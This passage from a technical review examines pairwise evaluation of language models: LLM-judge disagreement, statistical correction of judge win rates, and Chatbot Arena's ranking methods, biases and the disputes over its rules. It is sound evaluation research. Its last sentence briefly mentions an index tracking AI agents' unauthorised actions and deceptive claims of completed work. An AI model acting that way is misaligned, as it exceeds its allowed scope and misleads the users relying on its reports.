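People mostly saw the same differences between two answers but disagreed about which mattered. In one analysis of LLM judges, for example, all 19 found one home-workout answer more specific than the other, and the 18 with a consistent view on insight all found the other answer more insightful. But the 19 judges split 11 to 8 on which was better overall.

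The human study is small. Most of its pairs were ones on which models disagreed, so the 62.1% figure is probably too low for ordinary pairs. Judges also don't always agree about specific attributes. When two LLM judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. Some disagreements that look like differences in taste are therefore disagreements about facts.

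Judging by different priorities can reverse a result. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked LLM judges to compare answers to coding problems from the viewpoints of four kinds of user. On the original prompts, GPT-5.1's win rate against the smaller GPT-OSS-20B was 3% from a beginner's viewpoint and 91% from an advanced user's. Because an LLM played the users, the result shows how much the criteria can matter, not how real beginners would vote.

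A majority label hides this disagreement. At 62% agreement, on average at most about 75% of people prefer the more popular answer. If the split is 75 to 25 on every pair, three raters chosen at random will have a majority for the less popular answer 16% of the time, and a judge that always picks the more popular answer will be marked wrong on those pairs. More raters or an expert can fix the label if the question has a correct answer, but if it is a question of taste, the split is itself the result, and a dataset that keeps only the majority label loses it.

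### Correcting a win rate with human labels

If researchers know how often a judge makes mistakes, they can correct its win rate without correcting any single verdict. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let θ be the true win rate according to people. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the judge picks the model when people prefer the model, and *q*₀ the probability that it picks the baseline when people prefer the baseline. Ignoring ties, the expected win rate from the judge is

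$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1-(1-\hat q_0)}$$

Suppose people prefer the new model 55% of the time, and the judge agrees with them 80% of the time whichever model they prefer. The judge correctly picks the new model in 44% of all comparisons (0.55 × 0.80) and wrongly picks it in another 9% (0.45 × 0.20), so the measured win rate is 53%. Correcting for the judge's errors gives (0.53 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.33/0.60, or 55%.

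A judge's errors shrink a real lead when they are equally common in both directions, but they can create a false lead when one direction is more common. Suppose a judge is biased toward the new model's style and agrees with people 85% of the time when they prefer the new model, but only 75% of the time when they prefer the baseline. If people prefer each model half the time, the judge will give the new model a win rate of 55%.

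The correction has a cost in precision. Researchers have to estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ from a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. The variance of the corrected win rate is approximately

$$\frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

where *n* is the number of test prompts, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of human-labelled pairs that the baseline and the model won. For the 55% example, with 805 prompts and 100 labelled pairs of each kind, the standard error is 5.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 66%, which is too wide to show that the model beats the baseline.

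Using the same 200 human verdicts without an LLM judge would give a standard error of 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected estimate from a judge can be more precise than the estimate from human verdicts alone. A judge that is equally accurate in both directions has to be more than about 85% accurate, even with unlimited test prompts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval.

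They also tested the correction on the Arena win rates of six models, with GPT-4.1 mini as judge and human labels for a random 10% of the pairs. The correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so they could distinguish only models with very different win rates.

Correction is more attractive if researchers can reuse one labelled sample for many models. With this method, the share of wins in the sample can differ from the share in the test, which some alternatives don't allow. Prediction-powered inference, for example, adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts in the labelled sample to the judge's win rate. If people preferred each side equally often in that sample, a judge that is right 80% of the time whichever side people prefer would show no average difference,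 and its 53% win rate would stay uncorrected.

The method assumes that *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the same in the labelled sample and the test. It also treats the human label as the truth, with any disagreement between raters already settled. Preference learning can easily break the first assumption, because training changes the answers that the judge sees. Suppose researchers measured 80% accuracy in both directions on answers from an older model, but the new model's style changes the rates to 85% and 75%, as in the earlier example. The judge would then report a win rate of 55% for two equally good models, and the correction would raise it to 58%, further from the true 50%. The labelled sample should therefore include answers from the new model itself, compared with the same baseline on the same kinds of prompts.

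## Evidence from public leaderboards built on human votes

Chatbot Arena is the largest use of pairwise judgement to compare language models. Faults in its ranking can carry over to the automatic benchmarks that researchers check against it.

The site opened in 2023 as a research project, later took the name LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on its main text leaderboard. In June, Arena counted more than 82 million votes across the whole platform, which also compares images, video and code.

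### From a vote to a ranking

On Arena, a user types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The user votes for one answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking. After each vote, the site draws a new pair of models.

Arena removes suspect votes, such as those from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the rest. It weights votes to compensate for some models appearing more often than others. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it gets a public score, and most models have more.

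If a model had 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the 95% confidence interval for its rating would extend about 22 Elo points in each direction. That is wide compared with the gaps between the top models. On 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the second model and 26 more than the tenth. Those leads correspond to expected win rates of 51% and 54%.

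Arena therefore publishes a rank spread, the range of ranks a model could have given all the models' confidence intervals. Suppose four models score 1,512, 1,503, 1,500 and 1,492, each plus or minus five points. The third model's interval runs from 1,495 to 1,505. Only the first model's interval is entirely above that range and none is entirely below it, so the third model's rank spread is 2 to 4.

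The leaderboard can also adjust for length and formatting, using the method that Arena-Hard-Auto later borrowed. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, LMSYS, August 2024) reported that the adjustment moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Human voters, like LLM judges, had evidently rewarded style, and length had the largest effect on both.

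The adjustment can remove credit that a model deserves, because working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The three researchers acknowledge this and propose randomised trials. Arena announced an exception for its search leaderboard in August 2025, which suggests that style control has become the usual setting.

Voters can have position bias as well. In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

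### Votes between near-copies

A single strength per model should predict how often any model beats any other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they sorted the pairs of models by how closely they were related. They then gave each kind of pair its own multiplier *k*:

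$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = k\,(s_A-s_B)$$

Ordinary Bradley–Terry sets *k* to 1 for every pair. Bakshi and colleagues fixed it at 1 for unrelated models and estimated the rest:

| Pair | Multiplier, ties dropped | 95% interval | Multiplier, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.19 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.10 |
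| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.06 |

A multiplier of 1.37 means that votes between two versions of a model are more one-sided than the versions' scores imply. A predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B more often than expected from their results against the same other models. Those results imply that the larger model should win 60.3% of their direct contests, a gap of 73 Elo points. It won 64.7% of 7,797 votes in which the voter chose a winner, which corresponds to a gap of 105 points.

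Thurstone's law may explain this. Two Llama models probably write in similar ways, so a voter's opinion of that style affects both and cancels out. The voter then chooses mainly on the few things that differ, such as whether the answer is right. When the models are unrelated, taste adds noise and pulls the win rate towards 50%. In Thurstone's formula, near-copies have a higher correlation *r*. If *r* is zero for unrelated models, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.47 for near-copies.

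The votes are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Contests between models with similar wording and formatting were more decisive, while similarity of meaning mattered less. Votes from 2025 on 53 newer models gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, which are in the same direction but less certain. The figure for versions is also less reliable than the 1.8 million votes might suggest, because it is based on only 17 pairs.

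The ranking hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the effect, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.9999, and no score moved by more than eight Elo points.

The effect matters more in preference learning, where researchers often compare a trained model with its own starting point. Suppose the trained model wins 60% of direct comparisons, which looks like a gain of 70 Elo points. If the multiplier of 1.37 applied, its score on a leaderboard of mostly unrelated models would rise by only about 51 points. The direct win rate correctly shows whether people prefer the new version to the old one, but it overstates how much the new version has improved relative to other models.

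The opposite mistake is to infer the win rate between two models from their results against a third. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate between two related models to within three percentage points. Votes from matches against other models left an error of 2.5 points, however many were collected. By the usual formula for sampling error, about 400 direct votes would be as accurate as an unlimited number of these indirect ones.

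The figure of 1.37 may not be right for a DPO-trained model. Preference training can change style a lot, which would make the two models less alike, and counting ties as half wins reduces the effect. Bakshi and colleagues also suggest that DPO may misjudge the gap between two answers sampled from the same model. Their evidence from human judgements of summaries is mixed, and they leave the question open.

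### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used data on about 2 million comparisons and 243 models to argue that Chatbot Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. They disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticises Chatbot Arena for letting companies test many unreleased models under code names and publish only the best score. The paper reports that Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before the release of Llama 4.

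Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result, just as choosing the best of many training settings does. If each of 27 equally strong variants received 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the highest score would on average be about 22 Elo points too high. With 3,000 votes each, it would be about 13 points too high.

In its reply, Arena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and pointed out that it fades as new votes arrive after release. It objected that the paper's estimate of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. Arena's estimate is plausible for an effect of luck alone. But even 11 points can move a model several ranks when 26 points separate first place from tenth, and a model's score gets the most attention on launch day, before the effect has faded.

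Private testing can also find a variant that voters really prefer. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a variant's high score can be poor evidence about the model that the developer releases to the public, as it was for Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes the operator's statement that Meta had entered a version customised for human preference and should have made this clearer.

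The two sides also disagreed about who received the most data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. (Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its developer may keep the training data and code private.) Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard and that the paper had counted only 8.8%. In the published paper, open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so little of this disagreement remains.

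Arena data matters because developers can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that an LLM judges Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't show that the model would improve as much in human votes. That is a fair defence of the leaderboard, but many preference-learning papers report Arena-Hard itself, where a method trained on Arena prompts can gain a large advantage over one trained on other data.

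Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and Arena has since adopted some of them at least in part:

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers see private results and may withdraw a model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed number; the limit is what the system can handle |
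| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Chances of appearing are "typically uniform", with adjustments |
| List every removed model | Public list of models retired from voting |

The sampling rule has changed considerably from an earlier LMArena policy that gave higher-scoring models a greater chance of appearing. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with lucky scores, but readers still cannot see how many variants a company tried.

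### Why other models affect a model's rank

Arena says its weighting keeps scores unbiased no matter how often each model appears. The scores still depend on which other models are on the leaderboard, just as an election result can depend on which candidates run.

In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and each candidate receives points based on their position in each ranking. Suppose there are three candidates, and each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three voters rank the candidates A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

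| Candidate | Borda points | Average win rate against the others |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60% |
| B | 7 | 70% |
| C | 2 | 20% |

The Borda points give the same order as the average win rates, because a candidate earns one point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate. Bradley–Terry gives this order too if every pair meets equally often. At the best fit, each competitor's predicted wins must equal its actual wins:

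$$\sum_{j\neq i} \text{observed } P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

The right-hand side increases with a competitor's strength, so the competitor with the higher average win rate also has the higher strength. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2024 paper by Siththaranjan and co-authors with showing the link to the Borda count.

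B comes first in the example even though three of the five voters prefer A to B. If C withdraws, A comes first. The result also depends on how voters rank B against C. If one of the three voters who prefer A had ranked C above B, B would have lost a point and tied with A, even though no voter had ranked A differently.

A model's rank on a real leaderboard can depend on which other models are included, even when nobody cheats. In a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, Fleisig and colleagues found that including or excluding one family of models could move another model by up to four places. Losing data explains some of the movement, because removing the same number of random votes also changed ranks. But for 38% of models, adding or removing one other model raised their rank by more than random removals did.

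The team also simulated deliberate manipulation. Dishonest votes could raise a model by up to 20 places, while skewing the choice of prompts or adding other models could each raise one by up to 15. Doing both of the latter together could raise one by up to 45. Some models barely moved. The simulations added up to 10,000 votes or ten models, and the team didn't test the live site. Arena's text leaderboard has about 90 times as many votes, and the team found that the effort needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes.

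Their proposed safeguards include verifying voters, looking for suspicious voting patterns, and limiting how many similar models can be submitted at once. Grouping prompts by type or language and giving each group equal weight would reduce the effect of a skewed choice of prompts. They also tested a version of Bradley–Terry that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It cut the largest gain from added models from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places.

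Even when every vote is honest, first place can depend on very few of them. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that removing five carefully chosen votes out of 57,477 changed the top model, while removing random votes hardly affected the ranking. Across their datasets, it took on average 13 times as many changes to put one model above another by more than their confidence intervals. This is a good reason to treat a narrow lead as a tie, but it doesn't show that the whole ranking is unreliable.

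### What the votes measure

Arena's voters judge answers to their own requests, so they know what they wanted. Very many people take part, and they submit new prompts every day. Fixed sets of 500 or 805 prompts lack these strengths.

A large number of votes reduces random error but doesn't make the voters representative. People choose whether to visit the site and how often to vote, so groups that vote more have more influence. The overall score also depends on what visitors ask. By Arena's classification, about a third of prompts are hard, and only 5.5% are expert-level. Normally only one user judges each pair of answers, so the votes don't measure how often a second person would have agreed.

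Voters may also miss mistakes, particularly when they ask a question because they don't know the answer. Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, but it sells human evaluation and so has a commercial interest in criticising free public votes. Some disagreement is also normal, and the experts who judged MT-Bench disagreed with each other too.

Expert voters don't completely solve this problem. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, who compared models' answers to medical questions the clinicians had asked. Only 153 preferences came with a written reason. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. A clinician's vote for one answer therefore doesn't show that the other was wrong. Clinicians may still care just as much about accuracy, because detail may decide the choice when both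 answers are correct.

Votes are an even weaker measure of safety. A user who asks for help with something dangerous may well prefer the model that provides it, and other people affected by the answer don't vote on it. Arena now measures some safety problems separately. According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), the Alignment Index introduced in October tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed a task when AI agents do real work for users.
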